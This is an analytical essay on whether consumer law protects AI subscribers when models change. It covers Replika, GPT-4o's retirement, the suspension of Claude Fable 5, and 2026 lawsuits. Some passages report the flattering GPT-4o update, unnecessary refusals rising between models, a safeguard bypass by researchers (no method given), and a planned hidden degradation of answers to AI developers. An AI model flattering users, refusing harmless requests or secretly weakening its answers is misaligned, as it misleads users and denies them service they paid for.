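Subscribers may also not be allowed to automate the test. Anthropic's consumer terms generally prohibit using the service through a bot or script, and OpenAI's prohibit extracting answers automatically. To comply, a subscriber would have to enter 420 prompts by hand, twice. She could pay to run them through the programming interface, but the app may use a different system prompt and filters, so the results wouldn't prove what she had received in the app.

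### What a plaintiff could prove

A well-run test can show that answers under the same model name changed between two dates, and by roughly how much, but not why. In the United States, the plaintiff must also show a misleading claim or omission, so a test would help most if the provider had sold access to a named model and secretly rerouted some requests, or had promised that a fixed version would not change. The test might persuade a judge to let the case continue, and the plaintiff could then ask for the provider's own records. Those would be much better evidence, because they should show which model answered and when engineers changed it.

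The same test is more useful to a European subscriber, because she doesn't have to identify the cause of a shortfall. But the test must measure something that the contract or normal standards cover, such as whether the model can still do ordinary coding tasks. A change in tone probably wouldn't be enough.

A change can be statistically clear and still too small to matter to a customer. Facchini needed thousands of requests to detect the changes in GPT-4.1, and someone asking the model about one startup would not have noticed them. Some changes may also be improvements. If OpenAI had deliberately reduced the model's preference for elite universities, an investor who wanted a fair assessment of founders would have little reason to complain.

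Anyone considering a claim would benefit from saving evidence early. When Facchini tried to confirm which OpenAI model had answered in September 2025, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. A subscriber will have a better case with dated copies of her prompts and answers, and screenshots showing the model's name, than with memory alone.

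## Studies of users who lost a model: Replika and GPT-4o

Saved answers and screenshots can show that a model changed, but an unfairness claim also requires an injury. Most subscribers lose little money when a provider changes or retires a model. Some say they have lost a friend, and researchers have studied that loss among users of the companion app Replika and of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Whether distress counts as injury

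Emotional harm doesn't ordinarily count under the FTC's unfairness test, but the example in the agency's 1980 letter was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes, which is very different from losing a daily companion. The agency allowed for a possible exception in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, which it compared to debt collectors' harassing late-night calls. Evidence that a model change made people ill would therefore be much more useful for an unfairness claim than evidence that it made them sad.

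A monthly subscriber can avoid paying for a worse service by cancelling, but cancelling doesn't bring her companion back. So if the FTC counted grief as an injury at all, it would have little trouble showing that users couldn't reasonably avoid it.

Contract law sometimes compensates people for distress. In *Moore v Scenic Tours* (2020), the High Court of Australia held that a passenger could claim for disappointment after floods ruined his river cruise, because he had paid for enjoyment. English courts take a similar approach to contracts whose purpose is pleasure or peace of mind. A companion app fits that description better than ChatGPT, which people also buy for coding and homework.

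### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika, from the US company Luka, gives each user a customisable companion to talk to. Basic conversation was free in 2023, and a subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could also flirt and have sexual conversations with their companions, a feature called erotic role-play.

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The authority gave Replika's developer, Luka, 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country, without telling users. Companions that used to flirt back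 now replied, "let's change the subject". Users were so upset that moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On 24 March Luka let users return to their old companions, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

The order would have been a good reason to change the service in Italy, but it was a weaker reason to change it for adults in Texas, and no reason to change it without telling users. The subscribers with the strongest claims were probably those who had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription, because they couldn't limit their loss by skipping the next payment.

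### What the Replika studies measured

De Freitas and colleagues ran five main studies. In the surveys and experiments, participants rated their grief on a 100-point scale.

| Design | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey comparing relationships | 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit | Users felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member |
| Survey about imagined losses | 120 users recruited through Replika's official Reddit and Discord communities | Expected grief of 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand |
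| Comparison of Reddit posts before and after the removal | 12,793 posts by 3,784 people, January and February 2023 | Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day |
| Experiment with an imagined update that made the companion cold | 320 users of companion apps | Grief of 51 after the update, against 8 with no change |
| Experiment with imagined improvements | 302 users of companion apps | Grief of 21 after better language skills and 40 if the companion could love hundreds of people at once, against 14 with no change |

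Only the Reddit study measured reactions to a real change. The researchers found a larger shift in tone than in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the season or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the result.

The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI, presents this increase as part of the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm mental health. But De Freitas and colleagues accept that the Reddit comparison can't establish cause. Their causal evidence comes from the experiments, in which people imagined an update and rated how they would feel. Those ratings can't diagnose a mental health problem. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious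 mental health problems, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, and 32 linked them to changes in Replika.

Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number of mental health posts. A court would find this complaint much easier to deal with, because these users apparently thought they were no longer getting what they had paid for. In the cold-companion experiment, participants also valued the changed app less. The researchers estimated that the feeling of losing the original companion accounted for about 37 points of this fall on a 100-point scale.

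In the survey about imagined losses, users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app or car as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. This suggests that by "mourn" they meant something other than strong disappointment.

Letting people return to the old companion reduced their grief after the cold update from 51 to 39, still far above the 16 reported by people who had the same option but whose companion had not changed. When the companion had not changed, offering the option doubled grief from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

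Even technical improvements caused some grief, but that grief would probably carry little weight under the objective test of harm in Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive.

### GPT-4o from rollback to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as a general assistant. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 is an example of users liking something that was bad for them. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the small group who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It later listed emotional over-reliance among the risks of such flattery. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April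 and promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not".

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. Customers lost the older models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts (Willison, 2025). After protests, Sam Altman agreed within days to bring GPT-4o back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by 12 August the model was in the standard menu for all paying customers, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

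Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted Altman calling the sudden removal of models that people used in their work "a mistake". He also said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering.

On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. The rerouting began that month, but The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't notify users when it switched models. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) reported that users couldn't turn the system off either.

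Altman's remark in August gave subscribers a reason to expect a label showing which model was answering. They would have a stronger deception claim about the missing label than about the rerouting, which OpenAI had announced. OpenAI could have resolved that complaint by adding the label, and still rerouted messages to the more cautious model.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026, it said that its newer models had better personalities and more support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give safety as a reason.

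OpenAI didn't specify which users it counted for the 0.1% figure. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so the share would look small if OpenAI included everyone who used ChatGPT. If the figure applied to the 800 million weekly users that Rauh and colleagues mention, it would mean about 800,000 people, though fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day.

Fifteen days' notice was also too short for monthly billing. Someone who paid $20 on 28 January, the day before the announcement, lost GPT-4o for the second half of her month, which had cost her about $10. With 30 days' notice, almost every monthly subscriber could have heard the news before deciding whether to pay for another month. OpenAI later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its release notes.

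Businesses and schools could keep using GPT-4o within custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Programmers could still use a fixed version from November 2024 through OpenAI's API. But Wu found that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. A subscriber who switched to the API could therefore still use GPT-4o, but not necessarily the same version she had used in ChatGPT.

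### What the "keep4o" posts show

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, mainly on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend, and 13% described practical dependence. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal "a huge blow to business". This loss is closer to an ordinary financial injury, though consumer law may not protect someone who bought the service for work.

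Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The rate was 52% for posts with words like "forced", but there were only 31 of those. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a protest. If so, OpenAI might have avoided much of the anger by leaving GPT-4o in the menu for a few months.

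Wu's study is much larger and covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classified them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement.

Another 27,560 posts, some of them the same ones, made specific demands:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
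|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, such as rerouting and safety mechanisms | 21% |
| Fairer notice and replacement | 12% |
| Compensation or another remedy for losses | 1% |

Consumer law is a poor match for these demands. Its remedy is mostly money, which hardly anyone asked for, and courts would be reluctant to order a company to keep running a model. It can do more about the most common demand, that companies be honest about what they changed, because an agency can require this.

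These percentages are rough. Wu has so far published checks for the reasons, using 200 posts and one human reader, but not for the demands.

A bigger problem is that the people who posted don't represent users as a whole. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who barely noticed the change had no reason to use a protest hashtag. Even if 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o, Wu's accounts would be less than 1% of them. The studies are good evidence that some people were deeply upset, but they can't show how common this was. The Replika surveys have the same weakness, because the researchers recruited from the app's most devoted communities.

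People can also misjudge what they have lost. Because users had called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of OpenAI's models on clinical measures of psychological safety. It concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If a court accepted this finding, subscribers would struggle to prove that the new model was less caring, but they could still argue that it differed in other ways that mattered to them.

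### The campaign's complaints under EU law

In March 2026 the campaign published its *#keep4o EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide*, with a template letter for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers in 29 countries. The guide tells subscribers to complain to OpenAI, save the reply, and then go to their national European Consumer Centre, a free service that helps with cross-border disputes. The Irish centre would usually be involved because OpenAI's European customers have contracts with an Irish company. Mediation is voluntary, so OpenAI could decline.

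The guide is advocacy, and its legal argument is only partly correct. It is accurate about Article 19's notice requirement and the right to end the contract. But its template demands either the return of GPT-4o or a partial refund, and Article 19 doesn't by itself entitle subscribers to the old model.

The template also doesn't state that the subscriber is ending her contract, which is how she would get a refund under Article 19. For a model retired on 13 February, the 30-day period for ending the contract would normally have ended on 15 March. A subscriber who found the guide in March and followed its suggestion to wait two or three weeks for a reply could easily have missed the deadline. If OpenAI never sent her a proper individual notice, she could argue that the 30 days had not begun.

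The guide's factual evidence varies in quality. Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" is useful because he made it to paying customers about GPT-4o, although a court would have to decide whether fifteen days was plenty. The guide also cites an October 2025 livestream in which he reportedly said there was "no plan to sunset 4o". That statement would be misleading only if OpenAI had such a plan at the time.

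The campaign's most useful evidence may be a test in which the rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 4.0% with GPT-4o to 17.7% with GPT-5.2. If this is accurate, a subscriber would lose about 14 more answers per 100 harmless requests, and she could prove the loss without describing her feelings. But software scored the answers, and the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would produce far more refusals than most people see.

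### When the attachment is the harm

A provider could reply that users' distress and protests are symptoms of emotional reliance on the model, and so prove the change was necessary. According to Wu, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can influence people to oppose its withdrawal.

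*Alignment Is Not Enough* describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2021, before Replika's change. The researchers found signs of emotional dependence, including users who felt that Replika had needs of its own that they had to meet. Removing such a companion might be good for someone in the long run, even if the first month is terrible.

Other users seem to have benefited. One person in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which companion apps reduced loneliness. Nobody can weigh these effects properly yet because the studies are too short. The Replika posts end in February 2023, before Luka restored the old companions, and Wu's end less than seven weeks after GPT-4o's retirement. None of these studies followed the same people long enough to show whether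 they recovered, became ill or found another chatbot.

In an unfairness case, this argument belongs under the benefits part of the test. The FTC would weigh the grief the change caused against the dependence, and perhaps the deaths, it prevented. The provider would have a stronger case than when it blocks questions about weapons, because the people it is protecting are its own customers, but it would still need evidence that the change helped them. OpenAI could make this argument more easily for the September rerouting than for the 2026 retirement, which it justified by low usage and better replacements.

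A company that designed its product to create attachment, as Luka did with Replika, can't easily claim that customers should have avoided becoming attached. Rauh and colleagues found highly humanlike design in all five companion apps they examined. Replika's companion lives in a virtual room that users can decorate, and it keeps a diary, which adds to the impression that it is active while the app is closed. New Replika users also answer questions about their mental health.

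On the current evidence, the FTC would probably lose a case based only on users' grief. It would have a better chance if doctors' records showed that a sudden change had made people ill, and if the company had ignored warnings. A misleading promise by the company would help the FTC more, because it can prove deception without proving emotional harm.

Attachment can also delay changes that users need. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators may have limited time to control a model's behaviour before too many people become attached to it. It also considers why companies might keep such models running for longer than is technically sensible. These risks are a good reason to address dependence early, when changing the model would hurt fewer people.

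The right amount of notice depends on the danger. Dependence usually builds over months, so a provider can often announce a retirement several weeks ahead and let people save their conversations. One user in Lai's sample wished for "a chance to say goodbye", which OpenAI could easily have offered. Lai also suggests helping people carry parts of the relationship over to a new model, though this could also preserve the dependence. If a model is encouraging someone to kill himself, the provider should change it immediately and direct distressed users to human help.

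## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for everyone three days later, after the US government barred foreigners from using it. The model came back on 1 July with a stricter safety classifier, and from 20 July many subscribers had to pay extra for it. In six weeks, a legal order, a safety restriction and a pricing change affected the same customers, so the four legal questions can be applied to all three for the same product and company.

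One company's experience can't show how providers usually behave. No court or agency seems to have ruled on any of these steps, so conclusions about their legality are predictions. The case is also poor evidence of whether consumer law influenced Anthropic, which gave other reasons for its actions in its main announcements.

| Period in 2026 | What a subscriber to the basic paid plan, Claude Pro, could use |
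|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5 at no extra cost |
| 13 to 30 June | Older Claude models only |
| 1 to 19 July | Fable 5 for up to half of her weekly usage limit |
| From 20 July | Fable 5 only with usage credits, which cost extra |

### Rerouting from the first day

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. It differed in having extra safety classifiers, which detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the app told the user.

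In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner. They would sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

That average did not reflect biologists' experience, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Within three days of the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. It later defended the decision, saying that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

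Professional testers had trouble too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that they had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable's score. The testing company Vals AI published scores calculated both ways. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 56% with refusals counted as failures. On the company's overall index, the two scores were 75.1% and 74.9%.

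Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable on about 8% of tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the figure was about 35%. Neither result disproves Anthropic's 5% figure, since these tests contain far more science than most people's conversations. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic keeps everything sent to the model for 30 days and the foundation wanted to keep its questions private.

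A chemist who subscribed because Fable topped the rankings would therefore often have received answers from a different model. She would still struggle to show that Anthropic misled her, because the launch announcement described the rerouting and the app labelled each switch. Her claim would be stronger if the page where she subscribed had advertised Fable's scientific ability without mentioning the limits.

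Anthropic also has the stronger case on unfairness. The customer could see the switches and cancel, and blocking help with biological weapons has an obvious benefit. The contract question doesn't arise, because the classifiers were part of the product from the start. On conformity, a European judge would compare the service with similar ones, and would find it hard to call Opus 4.8's answers substandard when it had been Anthropic's best generally available model until that week.

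People who used Fable through another company's app had less protection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, the programming interface blocks a flagged request by default and gives the developer a reason. Developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if the block comes before any text has appeared, the streamed text doesn't show the switch to Opus 4.8, although the usage record still identifies the model that answered.

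The developer's customers will learn about the switch only if the developer tells them. An app that advertises Fable 5 but delivers Opus 4.8 without saying so could be deceptive, even though Anthropic told the developer about the switch. The financial loss would usually be small. As Bricken and colleagues describe, Anthropic doesn't charge for the text of a request that it blocks before the model starts answering.

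### The safeguard users couldn't see

The first version of the system card described another restriction for people developing the most advanced AI models. Fable would still answer their questions, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful. Willison (2026) quoted the original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up competitors who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

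Anthropic had disclosed that this safeguard existed but planned to hide each use of it. It estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If it were applied at random, someone making 500 ordinary requests a month would encounter it about once every seven months. The organisations concerned could be affected far more often. If they sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers, though they probably sent more than average, which would lower that share.

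*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that the model would become "a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's research. Some of the critics normally agree with Anthropic about safety.

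Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It changed the safeguard to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as the other safeguards did, and recorded the change in the system card on 11 June. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers.

This was the step most open to a deception claim. The FTC's proposal, published three weeks later, would probably treat this kind of hidden refusal as deceptive, and neither of its exceptions clearly covers AI development.

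Anthropic's best defence would be that it had disclosed the practice, although the disclosure was only one paragraph in a 319-page system card. The defence is a little stronger than usual because the affected customers were AI developers, who do read system cards and found the paragraph on the first day.

An unfairness claim would also have some force, because people can't avoid a restriction they can't detect. Anthropic would have to show benefits, and it had said it was uncertain how severe the risks were. Hindering rival developers also helps Anthropic's business, so a judge would examine the safety argument more closely.

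The contract, however, favors Anthropic, because its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. That wouldn't help Anthropic against a university researcher whom the system had mistaken for a competitor. In Europe, the conformity rules would protect few of the people affected, because many were working for companies. Any damages would be tiny, since Anthropic announced the reversal after about a day.

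Public criticism got the hidden safeguard removed much faster than a lawsuit could have, but only because Anthropic had written about it. The safeguard affected three in every 10,000 requests, so an outsider testing the model would have had almost no chance of finding it.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

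The order did not cover American citizens, but they also lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government had acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), said that other public models had the same abilities, and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The detailed public account comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had restricted, so it is hard to judge how much danger the suspension prevented.

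Anthropic explained the withdrawal the same evening, so there is little basis for a deception claim. An unfairness claim would depend on whether it could have restricted access less. It could hardly have built a nationality check on a Friday night, but that defense may be less persuasive for the next provider to receive such an order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would protect domestic subscribers from losing a model unnecessarily, but would require asking everyone for identity documents.

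Outside Europe, Anthropic's terms let it change the service without notice, so it probably broke no contract. A European subscriber could ask whether her contract listed a legal order as a reason for changes. Even if it did, she might still have a right to end the contract under Article 19.

However, she would have trouble proving what she had lost. Anthropic had said from the start that her plan would include Fable only until 22 June, so the order deprived her of ten days of promised access.

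### Who could get a refund

Anthropic apologised to customers in its statement of 12 June but didn't mention refunds. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reported that the company was offering partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. The offer reportedly covered the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic does not appear to have published these terms itself. On its general refund page, it tells customers to check their eligibility through its support chat and doesn't mention the Fable offer. The dates therefore come from second-hand reporting.

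If the report is right, the refund was reasonable. Someone who paid $20 for a month on 9 June and cancelled on 20 June would have got back about $13, assuming Anthropic based the refund on the days left in her month. The ten lost days of Fable were worth less than $7, even if Fable was her only reason for subscribing. Limiting the offer to recent buyers also made sense, since someone who subscribed in January had paid before Anthropic promised anything about Fable.

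The deadline was harder on customers. They had eight days to decide whether to ask for a refund, and the government didn't lift its order until ten days after the deadline. A subscriber who held off, hoping Fable would return within a week, lost her chance of a refund and still couldn't use the model.

Customers in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom had more time. On its general page, Anthropic allows them a partial refund within 14 days of purchase, so someone who subscribed on 9 June could ask for one until 23 June. If Article 19 applied, an EU consumer could have cancelled as late as 12 July, by which time she would have known that Fable was back.

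How Anthropic told people about the offer could matter more than the offer's terms. FTC staff gave Nest credit for publicising its refunds widely, while Orkin got none for an option it mentioned only to customers who complained. Anthropic was close to Nest's position if it emailed everyone who had upgraded, and closer to Orkin's if people had to find the offer in a support chat.

### A stricter classifier on 1 July

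The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Its new classifier blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more.

This is the clearest example in Fable's history of a safety update to a model people were already paying for. Anthropic handled the notice well. It announced the classifier a day before release, acknowledged the disadvantage, and continued to label every switch to Opus 4.8, so a deception claim would have very little basis.

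The classifier's benefits are harder for Anthropic to explain, because it had argued that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, blocking that work prevented little harm and gave programmers more false alarms. Anthropic could reply that it developed the classifier with the government while Fable was offline, and that a stricter Fable was better for customers than none. That is probably its best answer to an unfairness claim, although it hasn't said that the government made the classifier a condition of the model's return.

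For a programmer in Berlin who had subscribed in June, the contract and conformity questions depend on how much worse Fable had become at ordinary coding. She could count the notices, but at 500 requests a month she would have made only about 65 requests in the four days before the suspension, too few for a reliable comparison. Only Anthropic had enough data to measure the change properly, and publishing the figure would have helped customers decide whether to keep subscribing.

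Anthropic has since loosened some of these restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the newest version still reroutes many questions about cybersecurity and biology, but that teams with legitimate work in these fields can apply for adjusted safeguards. This is a sensible way to help the chemist while keeping the protection for everyone else, provided an individual subscriber can qualify as easily as a large laboratory.

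### From included to extra

Anthropic had planned the pricing change at launch, for reasons unrelated to the order. It expected more demand than its computers could handle, so it planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans on 23 June. Subscribers would then need usage credits, which they buy on top of the monthly fee.

When Fable came back, Anthropic included it in paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly limit. Counting the four days in June, subscribers got 11 days of included access instead of the original 14. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out the shortfall.

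A few hours before the cutoff, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). Anthropic later extended it again, to 19 July. Subscribers got 23 days, more than Anthropic had first promised, though the cap on use applied in July. Many were still annoyed, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* described criticism of the repeated last-minute renewals.

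On 20 July, Fable became a standard part of the more expensive Max plan, again for up to half of the weekly limit. Pro subscribers had to use credits for it, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains. To soften the change, Anthropic offered each of them $100 in free credits. Under the terms in its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, they had to claim the credits by 2 August and spend them by 17 September.

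The $100 was five times the monthly fee of a $20 plan. Fable cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output on the programming interface, a token being a short piece of text. At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer cost 7 cents, so $100 would pay for about 1,400 such exchanges. Long coding jobs would use up the money much faster.

This was the easiest step for Anthropic to defend legally. It had given an end date from the beginning, so Pro subscribers had no good reason to expect permanent access to Fable. The contract allowed the change, and a service still conforms when it loses a temporary extra on the announced date. Anyone who disliked the change could cancel or use another Claude model. Someone who subscribed without seeing the end date would have a better case. She could argue under ROSCA that the date was a material term that Anthropic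 had to disclose before taking her billing details.

The moving deadline raises a different problem. Suppose a Pro subscriber upgraded to Max on the afternoon of 7 July because she thought she would lose Fable that night. By midnight she could have kept it without upgrading. If Anthropic had already decided to extend the period, its deadline would have been misleading, and EU law specifically bans false claims that an offer is about to end. But the reports suggest that Anthropic changed its mind because customers complained. Even so, offering to reverse upgrades made that day would have been fair and cheap.

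Because Anthropic offered Fable for short, dated periods, it also owed far less in refunds after the government's order than it would have if it had sold the model as part of a year's subscription. Other providers may do the same with models they might have to restrict or withdraw. Their customers would then know exactly what they were buying, but only for a week or two at a time.

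## Subscriber lawsuits against AI companies in 2026

On 14 June 2026, two days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a customer sued the company over how much use its most expensive plans included. Other subscribers sued that year over the quality of Claude Code, changes at the AI search company Perplexity, and an alleged agreement among four AI companies to slow down. Only the first of these suits seems to have produced a ruling so far, and the judge had to assume the subscribers' allegations were true.

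### What "20x more usage" meant

Anthropic's Pro plan cost $17 to $20 a month. Its Max plans cost $100 and $200, and the company promised on its sales pages that they gave "5x" and "20x" more usage than Pro. In *Class Action Complaint*, Kahn (2026) alleged that the Max plans gave far less. Karl Kahn, who lives in Washington, DC, had moved from Pro to the $100 plan in January 2026 and to the $200 plan in April.

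Claude subscribers had two allowances, one per five-hour session and one per week. The Max plans multiplied the session allowance by five or twenty but raised the weekly allowance by less. Kahn's evidence is a set of emails that Anthropic sent around 28 July 2025, when it announced the weekly limits. In them, Anthropic estimated how many hours a week most subscribers could use Sonnet 4, then one of Claude's main models.

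| Plan | Hours a week in the emails | Hours if the promise applied weekly | Actual multiple of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 200–400 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 800–1,600 | 6 |

Some of these figures exceed the 168 hours in a week because subscribers can run several copies of Claude Code at once.

Anthropic also advertised a 50% saving on the $200 plan. The plan cost twice as much as the $100 plan for supposedly four times the usage, which would halve the price per hour. On the Sonnet figures, subscribers got only 1.7 times the usage, so each hour cost about 17% more than on the $100 plan.

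Kahn found that one full session on the $200 plan could use 15% of his weekly limit, so seven would exhaust it. If the sixfold ratio applied to his work, a Pro subscriber could use about 22 full sessions, each much smaller than his, before reaching the Pro weekly limit. Someone who paid ten times as much could therefore be locked out earlier in the week.

According to Kahn, Anthropic sent each group of subscribers only the figures for its own plan, so nobody could compare the plans without seeing other people's emails. Individual subscribers could see what percentage of their weekly limit they had used, but not how many hours or tokens that represented. Anthropic gave its enterprise customers detailed usage analytics, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage*.

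The Max plans went on sale in April 2025, more than three months before Anthropic announced weekly limits. The "20x" claim may therefore have been roughly accurate at first and become misleading when Anthropic changed the service. Kahn bought his Max plans after that change, so he can challenge the advertisement without showing that the change itself was unlawful.

### The November ruling

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms clearly described extra usage per session and that the plaintiffs needed "impermissible leaps" to read them differently (Mealey's, *Anthropic*, 2026). It also argued that the subscribers were ignoring what its promises actually said, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

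Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 6 November. He asked whether the advertising could mislead a significant portion of consumers acting reasonably. Judges in that court rarely dismiss a case on this question before hearing evidence, and he didn't think this case was an exception. Because subscribers paid by the month, they could reasonably expect five or twenty times as much usage per month.

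An asterisk on one sales page led to a warning that usage limits applied. But the explanation that the multiples applied to each session was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages", according to the ruling quoted in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). The judge in the Uber case was similarly doubtful about fine print that corrects a prominent promise.

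Tse allowed the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to continue. Anthropic's terms of service guarantee no particular amount of use, so if the contract claim succeeds, a number on a sales page could bind a provider even when its formal terms do not.

One claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act also survived. Anthropic had argued that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service under the Act. That argument has worked for some other software companies, but Tse rejected it. The Act protects only people who buy for personal use, and Kahn had described using Claude Code for programming projects without giving enough detail to show that this use was personal. A second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, had given enough detail about his own use, so only Smith's claim under the Act continued.

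Tse dismissed the claims under California's other two consumer statutes, probably because those statutes give private plaintiffs refunds and injunctions but not damages. Since *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), federal courts in California have generally refused such refunds when damages would be adequate. Kahn had asserted in his original complaint that he had no adequate alternative, without explaining why.

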